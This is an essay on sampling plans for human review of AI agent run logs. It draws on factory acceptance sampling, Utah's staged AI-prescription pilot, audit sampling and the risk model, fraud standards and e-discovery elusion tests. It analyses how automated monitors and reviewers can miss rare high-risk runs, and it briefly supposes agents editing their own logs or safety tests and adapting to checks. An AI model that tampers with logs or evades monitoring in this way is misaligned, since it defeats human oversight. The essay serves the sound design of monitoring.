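A buyer who receives lots from the same supplier every week can also learn from the supplier's record. Military Standard 105 and its successors have three levels of inspection (normal, tightened and reduced) and rules for switching between them. Buyers start at the normal level. If two out of five consecutive lots fail, they move to tightened inspection, which usually means a lower acceptance number, or a larger sample if that number is already zero. They return to normal after five accepted lots in a row, but if quality stays poor, they stop accepting deliveries until the supplier has fixed the process. After ten accepted lots in a row and steady production, they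 may move to reduced inspection, with a sample about two-fifths as large, and they return to normal if a lot fails.

These rules reward good suppliers and put pressure on poor ones only if sampling can distinguish the two. In the running example, the laboratory has a 61% chance of passing its first ten weeks and qualifying for reduced inspection, even though each week contained ten high-risk runs. Its reviewers would then read 200 logs a week, and their weekly chance of finding a high-risk run would drop from 4.9% to 2%, so they would take about a year, on average, to find one and end reduced inspection. The chance that two lots fail in any given five weeks, which would trigger tightened inspection, is also only about 2%.

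In skip-lot plans, which Dodge also invented, a buyer who has seen a long run of good lots inspects only some of the later ones, perhaps one in four chosen at random, and accepts the rest unseen. Factories save money because each inspection may require setting up equipment or sending samples to a test laboratory. Reviewers of logs have few such costs, so they would do better to read 125 logs every week than 500 every fourth week. They would read the same total but have a chance of noticing a frequent new problem in the week it starts. The statistician W. Edwards Deming opposed most such compromises and argued that cost should decide between inspecting everything and inspecting nothing.

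### Continuous sampling and CSP-1

Some production lines run continuously and have no obvious boundary between one lot and the next. Much the same is true of agents that launch experiments day and night. In 1943 Dodge published a plan for continuous production, now known as CSP-1. Inspectors start by checking every item in the order of production. After i good items in a row, they check only a random fraction f of items. If they find a bad item, they return to checking every item until they find i good ones in a row again.

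If a share p of items is bad and bad items occur independently, three formulas describe how the plan behaves:

average number of items in a period of full checking = (1 − (1 − p)^i) / (p × (1 − p)^i)

average number of items in a period of sampling = 1 / (f × p)

average share of items checked = f / (f + (1 − f) × (1 − p)^i)

Suppose the laboratory sets i at 500 and f at one in 200, so that sampling 100,000 runs a week takes 500 reviews. If 2% of runs contain a serious coding error, the reviewers will almost never see 500 runs in a row without one. A period of full review would last about 1.2 million runs on average, and the reviewers would check 99% of all runs overall. The plan should respond to poor quality this way, although the laboratory would presumably fix its agents long before the full review ended.

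When high-risk runs have a prevalence of 0.01%, the plan adds almost nothing to plain sampling. The reviewers have a 95% chance of getting through the first 500 runs without finding one. They then sample for an average of two million runs before they find one, which takes 20 weeks, the same as under plain sampling. After that they return to full review, but only for about 510 runs on average before sampling resumes. In the long term they read 0.53% of all runs, compared with 0.5% under plain sampling.

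A longer qualifying period would make the plan more sensitive, but for a 95% chance of encountering at least one high-risk run before sampling begins, i would have to be about 30,000, which would take reviewers 60 weeks to read. Full review would also slow the experiments. Agents launch 500 runs in about 50 minutes, but reviewers need a week to read them, so the laboratory would have to limit its agents to 500 runs a week, just as a factory cannot run its production line faster than its inspectors can work.

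### Utah's staged checks on AI prescriptions

A state-approved medical pilot in Utah uses a similar scheme. In October 2026, the company Nolla Health announced that its AI could issue first prescriptions for acne in the state, based on a questionnaire and a face scan. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) reported three stages. For the first 100 patients, two doctors independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it. In the second stage, with up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions directly, and a doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least once a week. In the third stage, a doctor reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case that involved a side effect or that the AI passed to a human.

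Accounts of the details differ. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) described approval by one doctor, then daily reviews, then a weekly sample. The regulator's own account, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, supports the version with two doctors, weekly reviews and a monthly sample of at least 10%.

The company can advance only if its AI agrees with the doctors at least 95% of the time, no patient has a serious adverse event, and the state approves in writing. The regulator also requires that the AI never miss a hard stop, a rule that makes it refuse a case or hand it to a human, for example when a patient is pregnant or under 18. The company must report any severe adverse event, critical failure or data breach within 24 hours, and doctors then go back to reviewing every case.

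Like CSP-1, the Utah scheme starts with full checking, moves to checking a fraction of cases after a good record, and returns to full checking after a serious failure. It also has a middle stage, which CSP-1 lacks, in which doctors still see every case but can no longer prevent a bad prescription, only correct it. A laboratory could copy this by first approving every run before launch, then reading the log of every run afterwards, and finally reading only a sample of the logs.

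The test for moving on is also easier to pass than Dodge's. If each of the first 100 patients receives one prescription, 95% agreement allows five disagreements, so this is an acceptance plan with n = 100 and c = 5. Nolla says that clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations. An AI with exactly 96% agreement would have a 79% chance of passing, and one with 90% agreement would have only a 6% chance. CSP-1 with i = 100 would require 100 agreements in a row, which would take nearly 1,500 cases on average at 96% agreement. The easier test is reasonable if most disagreements are about which of two suitable creams to prescribe.

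For serious harm, Utah uses a zero-acceptance plan. If 500 patients complete the second stage without a serious adverse event, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 0.6% on the rate of such events. A system that seriously harmed one patient in 1,000 would have a 61% chance of passing. The plan also depends on doctors learning of the harm, which may appear weeks later or never be reported to them.

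Utah can accept these odds because it limited the possible harm in advance. The AI can prescribe only creams and other treatments applied to the skin, and it cannot treat severe acne. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the state is less willing to test an AI where a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo. Sampling therefore monitors a system whose worst mistakes are mostly mild. A laboratory that gave its agents wide permissions and relied on a 10% sample would lack the limits that make Utah's checks adequate.

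Critics object to the staged approach even in medicine. Public Citizen complained in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that it makes human review episodic when it should be continuous. The objection is strongest when a single case can cause harm, because a doctor who reads one case in ten does not see the other nine. It is weaker for repeated mistakes, which a 10% sample finds fairly quickly. If 20 prescriptions in a month contain the same mistake, the sample has an 88% chance of including at least one of them.

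We have little evidence yet about how such schemes perform. The stages of the Nolla pilot last at least four and eight weeks, so sampling could not begin before the end of December 2026. An older Utah pilot, in which Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions, has published results from five months of full review. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that the AI generally agreed with the doctors, but the sample was small and the doctors worked for Doctronic.

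### What counts as a lot of AI runs

Every plan above assumes that the sample resembles the rest of the lot. Random sampling ensures this on average within a lot, even a mixed one. Past lots are informative about the next one only if conditions have stayed the same. The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission required each lot to consist of a single type of product made under essentially the same conditions at essentially the same time. Truett likewise limits the method to tasks that a system performs repeatedly under the same conditions.

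A week of AI runs hardly fits that description. It may include small tests of arithmetic and experiments that modify a safety filter, launched by several versions of an agent with different permissions. The laboratory could define narrower lots, such as all runs by one version of an agent with one set of tools, but its reviewers would then have less time for each. If it divided the 100,000 runs into 20 equal lots, the reviewers could read only 25 logs from each. A clean sample of 25 is compatible with a prevalence of up to 11% in that lot. Reading 500 from each lot would mean reading 10,000 logs a week.

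Doctronic's pilot shows how broad lots can give a false impression of safety. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, an article by a law firm, reports that a doctor checks the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, followed by random sampling of about 10%. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the pilot used to advance after 250 prescriptions in total across all drugs. A group of drugs that made up 2% of prescriptions would have contributed only about five of those cases. Five error-free cases are compatible with an error rate of up to 45%, so that group would have advanced mainly on the record of other drugs. Checking 250 prescriptions in each group, as the new rule requires, lowers that bound to about 1.2% if all are error-free.

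The same reasoning explains why a laboratory should start a new record when it changes its agents. Suppose that midweek it gives 1,000 of the week's 100,000 runs a new tool for controlling outside computers, and all ten high-risk runs are among them. If reviewers treat the week as one lot, they will read about five of the 1,000 and will probably accept the lot, as they accepted earlier ones. If they treat the 1,000 runs as a new lot and spend the week's 500 reviews on it, they have a 99.9% chance of finding at least one high-risk run. They would review none of the other runs that week, but only the runs with the new tool lack a record.

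A new model version may behave differently on tasks that the old one handled safely. A new tool or permission can also change how the same model behaves. For example, an agent with no internet access may have a clean record only because its many attempts to reach outside computers failed. Once the laboratory connects it to the internet, that record is very weak evidence of what it will do.

Utah's contract with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), allows the company to use its AI only as its approved proposal describes, and any amendment requires written approval signed by all parties. A laboratory could require similar approval for changes to its agents and restart the count of clean runs after each one. Deciding which changes should trigger a restart is harder. Researchers may edit an agent's instructions every day, and if every edit triggered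 a restart, reviewers would never finish a qualifying period. If only a new model version triggered one, an agent could be given internet access and still receive the light checks it qualified for before it had that access.

One workable rule is to restart the record whenever a change gives an agent a new capability or replaces the model that makes its decisions. Under CSP-1 with i = 500, each restart would take reviewers a full week. A laboratory that made one such change a month would use about a quarter of its review capacity on restarts. If it made one every week, its reviewers would never reach the sampling phase.

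## How financial auditors use samples

Factory sampling plans usually count every bad item equally, but financial auditors cannot, because an error in a €10 million contract matters far more than one in a taxi receipt. Auditors have methods for favouring the largest items when they choose a sample and for combining the sample with other evidence. A laboratory could use both techniques.

### What an auditor's sample is for

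Before a company publishes its annual accounts, an outside auditor checks them for material misstatements, which are errors or frauds large enough to mislead people who rely on the accounts. The auditor does not promise to find every mistake. In *AS 1101*, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US listed companies, asks for reasonable assurance, meaning a suitably low risk of wrongly approving the accounts.

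Auditors in many countries follow International Standard on Auditing 530 (ISA 530) when they sample. The Irish edition, IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530* (2022), defines tolerable misstatement as the amount of money that the auditor wants to be confident the total error does not exceed. If an auditor checks every twentieth item in a list of 1,000 and finds that these 50 items overstate the account by $3,000, PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the American standard on sampling, allows the auditor to multiply by 20 and project a total overstatement of $60,000. In an account of $1 million with a tolerable misstatement of $50,000, a projected error of $10,000 would leave a comfortable margin, but a projection just under $50,000 would not, because the true total could easily exceed $50,000.

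Sampling risk is the risk that an auditor reaches a different conclusion from a sample than they would from checking everything. ISA 530 treats wrongly accepting an account as the more serious mistake, since wrongly rejecting one usually leads only to extra work.

A tolerable amount of error makes sense for money because small errors add up predictably and the company can correct them. A laboratory could set a similar limit for wasted computing time or faulty results, but it may be unwilling to tolerate even one high-risk run. The PCAOB justifies sampling by weighing the cost of examining everything against the consequences of a wrong conclusion. If those consequences are too serious to accept any uncertainty, the only alternative is to examine all the data.

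### Checking the rule and checking the run

Auditors use samples in two kinds of test. A test of controls checks whether the company followed its own procedures, such as a rule that a manager must approve every payment. A test of details checks whether the company recorded individual transactions correctly. For AI runs, a test of controls might check whether somebody approved each sampled run before it started, as the laboratory's rules required. In a test of details, reviewers would read each sampled run's log and judge whether the run was acceptable.

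For a test of controls, the auditor sets a tolerable rate of deviation, which is the highest share of items that can break the rule before the auditor stops relying on the control. In PCAOB's example, the tolerable rate is 5% and the auditor finds no deviations among 60 items, which is enough to rely on the control. If 5% of payments lacked approval, a random sample of 60 would contain only approved payments 4.6% of the time. Sixty approved runs would support the same conclusion in a laboratory, but at 100,000 runs a week, a 5% rate means 5,000 unapproved runs every week. Even if reviewers sampled 500 runs and found an approval for each, about 600 of the remaining runs could have started without approval.

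A transaction can be correct even if its approval is missing, and the PCAOB expects misstatements to be rarer than deviations from controls. A greater risk for a laboratory is that approvers stop reading what they approve, so that every run has an approval. A test of controls could then find no missing approvals and still be weak evidence that the runs were sound.

Reviewers can answer both questions from the same log. The PCAOB allows such dual-purpose samples if the auditor makes them large enough for the more demanding test and evaluates the two results separately. The laboratory would learn much more about its approvals than about high-risk runs, which are so rare that reviewers checking 500 entries would find none in most weeks.

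Sampling does not suit every control, and the PCAOB generally excludes controls that leave no documentary evidence. If a laboratory blocks its agents from the internet, engineers will learn more about whether the block works by trying to get past it than by reading 500 logs in which no agent tried.

### One-off faults, missing records and strata

ISA 530 allows auditors to treat an error in a sample as an anomaly only in extremely rare circumstances. The auditor must do extra work to establish, with a high degree of certainty, that the error does not affect the rest of the population. The same issue arises when a manager wants to leave one alarming run out of an estimate as a freak event. If several errors share a feature, such as a location or a type of transaction, the auditor may decide to examine every item with that feature. A laboratory that found a high-risk run could similarly read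 all the runs by the same agent version or from the same template. That would probably be a better use of the next 500 reviews than another random sample.

The standard also requires auditors to count a selected item as a failure if they cannot check it and have no suitable alternative. If five of the 500 selected logs were missing, the laboratory would have to report a failure rate of at least 1%, which projects to 1,000 runs a week.

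Auditors often divide a population into strata, especially by value, and project the errors in each stratum separately. In one of ISA 530's examples, 20% of the items make up 90% of an account's value. An auditor who samples only those items can draw a conclusion about that 90%, but needs other evidence about the remaining 10% unless it is too small to matter. Similarly, a sample of runs with internet access that contained no errors would provide no direct evidence about runs without it.

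### Monetary unit sampling

Monetary unit sampling selects individual units of money instead of transactions. Every euro in the account is equally likely to be selected, and the auditor examines whichever transaction contains the selected euro. A €50,000 invoice is therefore 50 times as likely to be examined as a €1,000 invoice.

The European Commission's *Guidance on sampling methods for audit authorities* (2017), written for the national bodies that audit EU-funded projects, describes a simple version. The number of selections is

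n = BV × RF / (TE − AE × EF)

BV is the book value (the total recorded amount), TE is the tolerable error, and AE is the error the auditor expects. RF is a reliability factor, which is 3.00 for 95% confidence (the same 3 as in the rule of three) and 2.31 for 90%. EF is an expansion factor that enlarges the sample when the auditor expects errors. If the auditor expects none, the formula reduces to n = BV × RF / TE.

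In the Commission's worked example, 3,852 projects have declared €4.2 billion of spending. The auditors want 90% confidence that errors are below 2% of that spending, or €84 million, and expect errors of 0.2%. The formula gives 136 selections, one for every €30.9 million. The auditors put the projects in random order and keep a running total of their spending. They choose a random starting point within the first €30.9 million, select the project whose spending includes that point, and then make another selection every €30.9 million along the running total.

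A project larger than this interval cannot fall between two selections, so the procedure always picks it. The example has 24 such projects, which account for a third of all spending. Auditors found €7.8 million of errors in them and did not scale this amount up, since they had checked every project of this size. For each smaller project in the sample, they calculated the share of spending that was wrong and multiplied it by the interval. A project with 12% of its spending in error therefore added about €3.7 million to the estimate, although its actual error was about €42,000.

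The total projected error was €41.1 million, less than half the tolerable amount. But adding an allowance for sampling risk gave an upper limit of €126.9 million, well above the tolerable amount. The auditors therefore could not conclude that errors were below 2%, even though their best estimate was about 1%.

### Replacing money with hazard points

A laboratory could use the same procedure by giving each run hazard points for the harm it might do. Suppose the week's 100,000 runs have 1,000,000 points in all, an average of ten each, and the laboratory will tolerate unacceptable runs worth up to 30,000 points. If it expects to find none and wants 95% confidence, the number of selections is

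n = 1,000,000 × 3 / 30,000 = 100

The interval is 10,000 points, so the procedure always selects a run worth 10,000 points or more. A run worth 1,000 points has a 10% chance of being selected, and an average run has a 0.1% chance. If all the selected runs are acceptable, the laboratory can conclude with 95% confidence that any unacceptable runs are worth less than 30,000 points in total.

With no expected errors and 95% confidence, the sampling interval is a third of the tolerable amount. Auditors therefore examine every item that could account for a third of the tolerable amount on its own. In the EU, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/67* (2023) requires auditors who use the standard form of monetary unit sampling to check every item above the interval, with narrow exceptions. The PCAOB leaves more to judgement but tells auditors to examine individually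 any item for which they should not accept sampling risk.

Certain selection is the most useful feature for a laboratory worried about serious harm, because it ensures that reviewers read every run with a very high score. This is practical only if there are few such runs. If 1,000 runs a week were worth 10,000 points each, the total would be at least 10 million points. With the same tolerance, the laboratory would need at least 1,000 selections, twice what its reviewers can read, so it would have to launch fewer such runs or hire more reviewers.

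Sampling runs by hazard requires a score for each run. A company's accounts already list amounts of money, but somebody would have to invent a scale for hazard. The researchers who launch a run are poor candidates for this job, because a low score spares them scrutiny, and the agent should not score its own work. A safety team outside the research groups could write the scale, and software could apply it to facts that the agent cannot change, such as whether a run has internet access or can edit a safety test. An automated monitor could also supply scores, but its mistakes would then affect which runs people read.

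The table shows the chance of reading at least one of the ten high-risk runs if each receives the same score. With 500 selections, the interval falls to 2,000 points and the tolerable amount falls to 6,000.

| Points given to each high-risk run | Chance of finding at least one with 100 selections | Chance with 500 selections |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 65% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 10% | 40% |
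| 10 | 1% | 4.9% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.5% |

If the scores are accurate, 100 score-weighted reviews are far better at finding dangerous runs than 500 random ones. If the dangerous runs get only average scores, 500 score-weighted reviews do no better than 500 random ones. If they get one point each, the chance of finding any is ten times lower than under random sampling. The laboratory could then report, correctly but misleadingly, that the week was within its limits, because ten dangerous runs with one point each use up only ten of the 30,000 points it tolerates.

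Auditors looking for overstatement are partly protected from this problem, because a fictitious €1,000 payment overstates the account by only €1,000. A run's score does not limit the harm the run can do in this way. A harmful run is more like an understated or missing item, which auditors cannot reliably find by sampling the recorded amounts. The PCAOB advises them to start from a different source, such as shipping documents that show sales the company never recorded. A laboratory could similarly start from its billing records for computing time or its list of permissions.

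A minimum score would limit the damage from bad scoring. With 500 selections, a minimum of five points would give every run at least a 0.25% chance of selection, which is half the chance under simple random sampling. Reviewers could also rescore each selected run after reading its log. If they often had to raise the score, the laboratory would know not to trust the scale.

### How other controls shrink the sample

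Auditors do not rely on sampling alone. The audit risk model, which the European Commission also explains, is

AR = IR × CR × DR

Audit risk (AR) is the chance that the auditor approves accounts containing a material error. Inherent risk (IR) is the chance that such an error arises before any controls operate. Control risk (CR) is the chance that the organisation's controls fail to prevent or correct it, and detection risk (DR) is the chance that the auditor's tests miss it. In a laboratory, inherent risk would come from what the agents try to do, control risk from weak permissions and approvals, and detection risk from the human review.

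The auditor chooses an acceptable audit risk, usually 5%, assesses the inherent risk and the control risk, and solves for the detection risk. If the inherent risk is 100% and controls stop half of all material errors, the detection risk can be as high as 10%. If controls stop seven in eight of them, it can be as high as 40%. The last column applies these levels to the hazard-point example.

| Control risk | Allowable detection risk | Confidence needed from the sample | Selections needed |
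|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 95% | 100 |
| 50% | 10% | 90% | 77 |
| 12.5% | 40% | 60% | 31 |

Good controls can therefore reduce the sample by more than two-thirds. But with 31 selections, the interval is about 32,300 points, so the sample could miss a single run worth the entire tolerable amount of 30,000. A laboratory that relies on its controls should keep a separate list of runs that people always read.

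The PCAOB's version of the model adds a factor for the auditor's other tests, such as comparing totals with what the auditor would expect. If controls miss 10% of material errors and the other tests miss 30% of the rest, the combined risk is 3%. That is already below 5%, so the auditor may not need a sample. A laboratory might similarly argue that nobody needs to read any logs because its containment measures stop 90% of high-risk runs and an automated monitor catches 70% of the rest.

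The 3% figure assumes that the monitor catches 70% of the runs that have already got past containment, and those may also be the hardest for it to recognise. If it caught only 20% of them, the combined risk would be 8%. Even a 3% risk would be too high if agents attempted ten high-risk runs a week, because one would get through both controls about every three weeks. PCAOB warns that its model is not a complete mathematical formula, and the Commission concedes that auditors may find it hard to put precise numbers on inherent and control risk.

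### Relying on new controls

Under the PCAOB's rules, auditors need evidence from tests of controls before they can assess control risk below the maximum. The European Commission recommends at least 90% confidence at the start of a funding period, when it expects assurance to be low because auditors have tested few of the systems. Auditors can lower the confidence level towards 60% if the systems have not changed since the previous period and there is reliable evidence that they worked, or later in the period if no material errors turn up.

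By this standard, most AI laboratories should start with the larger sample, because their controls are new. To justify a control risk of 12.5%, a laboratory could plant harmless imitations of dangerous runs and see whether its controls stop them. If the controls stopped all 23 imitations, the laboratory could be 95% confident that they miss no more than 12.5% of runs like those. To show a miss rate below 1%, the controls would have to stop 299 imitations in a row. It would be hard to make the imitations resemble dangerous runs that nobody has yet seen.

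Auditors can use very small samples when an organization's controls are mature. EU rules let them cap the sample at 50 items for programmes whose control systems work well or need only some improvement. Finding no errors in 50 items gives only about 64% confidence that the error rate is below the usual 2% limit, so auditors must rely on their assessment of the controls for the remaining assurance. A laboratory with untested controls would need far more than 50 clean reviews.

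The usual 5% audit risk is also unsafe to copy. The PCAOB notes that risk levels from other fields may not suit auditing, because an audit combines many related tests. Equally, auditing's risk levels may not suit other fields. If a serious problem arose every week before controls, a laboratory with a 5% audit risk would wrongly approve two or three weeks a year.

### Looking for fraud

Unlike someone who makes an honest mistake, someone committing fraud may try to deceive the auditor by forging documents or keeping a transaction out of the records. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) therefore has a separate standard on fraud. The latest version, *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025), applies to accounting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026. It warns that methods that work well for finding errors may fail to find fraud. *The Auditor's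 Responsibility for Fraud Detection*, from the American securities regulator, also cautions auditors against the bias that comes from concentrating on the risk of error.

The IAASB considers fraud by managers harder to detect than fraud by other employees, because managers can often alter records or override controls. An agent that can edit its own log or the test used to judge its work is in a similar position. An auditor who suspects that a document is not authentic must investigate further, and reviewers who suspect that a log has been altered should do the same.

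The standard requires auditors to make some of their procedures unpredictable by varying what, when and how much they check. Random selection already hides which runs reviewers will read. A laboratory could also vary the day of the review or check a kind of record it has never checked. How much this helps depends on whether agents can notice the checks and adapt to them.

Auditors must also test journal entries, the individual postings in a company's ledger, even when they consider the risk of management override low. They must obtain evidence that the list of entries is complete, ask staff about unusual activity, and select some entries from the end of the reporting period. A laboratory could apply the same rule to changes in logs, permissions and safety tests, focusing on the days before it decides whether to release a model.

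### Checking the whole ledger

Software can now test every entry in a ledger, for example by looking for duplicate payments or suppliers that share a bank account with an employee. This removes sampling risk. But as the PCAOB points out, an auditor can apply a procedure to every transaction and still miss a material misstatement. Asking customers to confirm every recorded debt, for instance, will not reveal debts that the company never recorded. Fieldguide, an audit-software vendor, likewise warns that testing every item against the wrong criteria does not tell auditors what they need to know.

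A laboratory could run software over all 100,000 logs each week to look for attempts to use forbidden websites or delete records. The software would find every case that matched its rules and had left a trace in a log. Someone would still have to judge the results. A rule that flagged 1% of runs would produce 1,000 flags a week, twice what the reviewers in the example can read, so they would have to sample the flagged runs. They would also have no time left for unflagged runs, which might include some of the serious cases.

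### What audits detect and miss

The best-known figures on how organisations discover fraud come from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE). Its report *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) draws on 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. Tips uncovered 43% of the frauds, internal audit 15%, management review 13%, automated monitoring of transactions or data 3%, and external audit 2%. Another 4% were discovered by accident, more than external audit uncovered.

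External auditors audited the financial statements of 83% of the victim organisations, but they were the first to find at most about one in 40 of the frauds there. The frauds they found first had typically lasted 18 months, compared with 12 for those revealed by tips. The losses were also typically more than twice as large as in the frauds revealed by tips, which fits an audit that aims to find material misstatements.

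These figures don't measure how often audits miss fraud. ACFE collected cases from fraud examiners, so its data leave out frauds that nobody discovered and frauds that audits deterred. Many of the frauds were also too small to be material to a large company's accounts, so an auditor could miss them and still have done the job properly. Still, the figures are a reason not to treat a clean audit as evidence that nobody is committing fraud.

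The results for automated monitoring are mixed. About 49% of the victim organisations had proactive data monitoring or analysis, but only 3% of frauds were first detected by automated monitoring. Those frauds had typically lasted seven months, less than half as long as those that external auditors found. ACFE also reports that median losses and durations were about 50% lower at the 44% of victim organisations that had surprise audits. This is only a correlation, and organisations that carry out surprise audits may be better run in other ways.

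More than half of the tips came from employees, and about a third came from outsiders such as customers and suppliers. Frauds at organisations with a formal way to report suspicions typically lasted 11 months, compared with 17 at those without one. A laboratory could give its engineers and outside companies a similar way to report strange behaviour by its agents. These reports take reviewers little time and can lead them to a run that their sample would almost certainly have missed, but only if somebody notices the run.

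## Weighting the sample by risk

Hazard points weight a sample by the harm each run could do. A laboratory can also weight it by how suspicious each run looks. An automated monitor, software that reads logs and flags or scores them, can check all 100,000 runs. Reviewers can then spend most of their time on the runs it flags, which greatly improves their chance of finding a dangerous one. But flagged runs are not typical of all runs, so reviewers have to correct for how they chose them before estimating anything about the rest.

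### What a flag is worth

A monitor's sensitivity is the share of high-risk runs that it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless runs that it flags. If the laboratory's monitor has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, it flags eight of the ten high-risk runs and about 5,000 of the 99,990 harmless ones. Only about one in 626 flagged runs is high-risk, so a reviewer who opens a flagged log will nearly always find a false alarm.

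The flags are still very useful, because only one in 47,500 of the unflagged runs is high-risk. If the reviewers spend all 500 reviews on flagged runs, they read a tenth of them. Each of the eight high-risk flagged runs then has a 90% chance of going unread, and the chance that all eight do is about 0.9^8, or 43%. The detection probability is therefore 57%, compared with 4.9% for a plain random sample. (As before, this assumes that reviewers recognise every high-risk run they read.) On average, though, they find only 0.8 high-risk runs a week and miss 9.2.

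With so few reviewers, lowering the false-alarm rate helps more than raising the sensitivity. A monitor that flagged all ten high-risk runs with the same 5% false-alarm rate would raise the detection probability only from 57% to 65%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% instead would raise it to 99.6%, because the reviewers could read half of the flagged pile. In practice, a stricter flagging threshold also reduces sensitivity somewhat. But even if sensitivity fell to 40%, the flagged pile would contain four high-risk runs among about 1,000, and the reviewers would have a 94% chance of finding at least one. The other six high-risk runs would be in the unflagged pile, where reviewers are very unlikely to find them.

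### Correcting for unequal chances of selection

Suppose the reviewers read 400 flagged runs and 100 unflagged ones, chosen at random within each group. The inclusion probability is then about 8% for a flagged run and about 0.1% for an unflagged one.

The raw results of such a sample are misleading. If 2,000 of the week's runs contained a serious coding error, half of them in each pile, the reviewers would find about 80 faulty runs among the 400 flagged ones and one among the 100 unflagged ones. That is 81 out of 500, or 16%, when the true rate is 2%.

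The standard correction is the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, named after the two statisticians who published it in 1952. It divides one by the inclusion probability (π) of each faulty run in the sample and adds up the results:

estimated number of faulty runs = Σ 1/π

Each faulty run found in the flagged pile therefore counts as about 12.5 runs, and each one found in the unflagged pile counts as about 950. The reviewers found 80 faulty runs in the flagged pile and 1 in the unflagged pile, so the estimated total is 80 × 12.5 + 1 × 950 = 1,950, close to the true 2,000.

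The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over many samples. A faulty run with an inclusion probability of 8% appears in 8% of samples and counts as 12.5 runs each time, so its average contribution is exactly one. The same is true for any inclusion probability above zero. A run that can never be selected contributes nothing, whatever weights are used.

This is why every run needs some chance of selection. If the reviewers read only flagged runs, their estimates would average eight high-risk runs a week instead of ten. If an update to the agents then made the monitor much worse, so that it flagged only one of the ten, the average estimate would fall to one. The laboratory's safety figures would appear to improve because the monitor was missing more high-risk runs.

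A very small chance of selection avoids the bias but makes the estimates vary widely. If the reviewers read one unflagged run each week and it turned out to be faulty, it would count as 95,000 faulty runs. The estimated total would be right on average over a very long period, but too variable to be useful in any particular week.

### Dividing the reviews between strata

The flagged and unflagged piles are two strata, and how the laboratory should divide its 500 reviews between them depends on what it wants to learn.

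If the aim is to find a high-risk run, a review of a flagged run is worth about 76 reviews of unflagged ones, so all the reviews should go to the flagged pile. If the aim is to estimate how many high-risk runs there are, the usual rule is Neyman allocation. The number of reviews in each stratum should be proportional to

N × √(p(1 − p))

where N is the number of runs in the stratum and p is their prevalence of the fault. The square root measures how much runs in the stratum differ from one another, since a stratum in which all the runs are alike needs few reviews. For the running example, this rule gives about 160 reviews to flagged runs and 340 to unflagged ones. A laboratory would have to guess the two prevalences, perhaps from earlier weeks.

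The table compares the results of different divisions. The fourth column gives the maximum number of high-risk runs that could still be in the unflagged pile, at 95% confidence, if all the reviews there were clean. The last column gives the standard deviation of the estimated total, which measures its typical error.

| Flagged runs read | Unflagged runs read | Chance of finding at least one high-risk run | High-risk runs still possible among the unflagged | Typical error of the estimated total |
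|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | 57% | no limit | biased |
| 400 | 100 | 49% | 2,800 | 45 |
| 250 | 250 | 34% | 1,130 | 30 |
| 160 | 340 | 23% | 830 | 28 |
| 25 | 475 | 4.9% | 600 | 45 |

The last row samples both piles at the same rate, so it performs about as well as a plain random sample. Reading 400 flagged runs and 100 unflagged ones makes detection ten times as likely without making the estimated total less accurate. However, none of these divisions gives a useful estimate of the number of high-risk runs, since even the best has a typical error of 28 when the true number is 10.

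Weighting can also make other estimates worse. In the example with 2,000 coding errors, the estimate from the 400/100 division is typically off by about 970, compared with about 630 for a plain random sample of 500. The monitor is designed to detect danger and is only moderately good at picking out coding errors, so the estimate depends heavily on the few unflagged runs that the reviewers read. A laboratory that wants to track ordinary quality may do better with a separate plain random sample.

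Strata can be based on more than the monitor's flags. In their guide to log analysis, Dubois and colleagues recommend oversampling categories that are rare but critical, such as conversations about mental health crises that make up only 5% of a chatbot's traffic. To check a monitor, they suggest sampling across its categories and levels of certainty, including cases close to its threshold. A laboratory could therefore make a separate stratum of runs that scored just below the threshold, since a dangerous run that the monitor missed may well have scored fairly high.

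### The elusion test

Lawyers also have to check the material that a search did not select. In American lawsuits, each side must hand over relevant documents, and a company may use search terms or software to find them among hundreds of thousands of emails. In an elusion test, the company's lawyers read a random sample of the discarded documents, which they call the null set. The elusion rate is the share of the sample that turns out to be relevant. Multiplying this rate by the size of the null set estimates how many relevant documents the search missed. Reviewing the 100 unflagged runs in the laboratory's sample is an elusion test of its monitor, and Dubois and colleagues likewise advise reviewing runs that a monitor did not flag.

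The court order in *Deal Genius, LLC v. O2COOL, LLC*, a 2023 patent dispute, which FindLaw reproduces, describes a search that missed important documents even though its elusion test went well. Deal Genius sampled 2,397 of the 590,706 documents in its null set and found two relevant ones, an elusion rate of 0.08%. The other side then asked for one more search, using two people's names. That search returned 28 documents, all of them relevant, and none had been in the sample.

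A properly drawn sample would usually produce this result, though the order treated it as a reason to doubt the test. The sample covered about 0.4% of the null set, so it had roughly a 90% chance of containing none of those 28 documents. A targeted search found them easily because somebody knew what to look for. A laboratory that suspects a particular kind of misbehaviour should similarly search all the logs for it, since a sample of the unflagged runs is very unlikely to include the few that show it.

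A low elusion rate can also make a poor search look good. The order quotes a warning from two specialists in document review, Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack, that the rate measures only what a search missed, not what it found. The court-appointed lawyer who wrote the order applied the elusion rate to the whole null set, by then 662,502 documents, and estimated that about 530 relevant ones remained. Deal Genius had handed over 54 documents from these searches. If the searches really missed 530, they found only about one relevant document in ten. The problem is worst when the thing sought is rare. In the running example, the monitor has an elusion rate of 0.002%, but a monitor that never flagged anything would still have a rate of only 0.01%.

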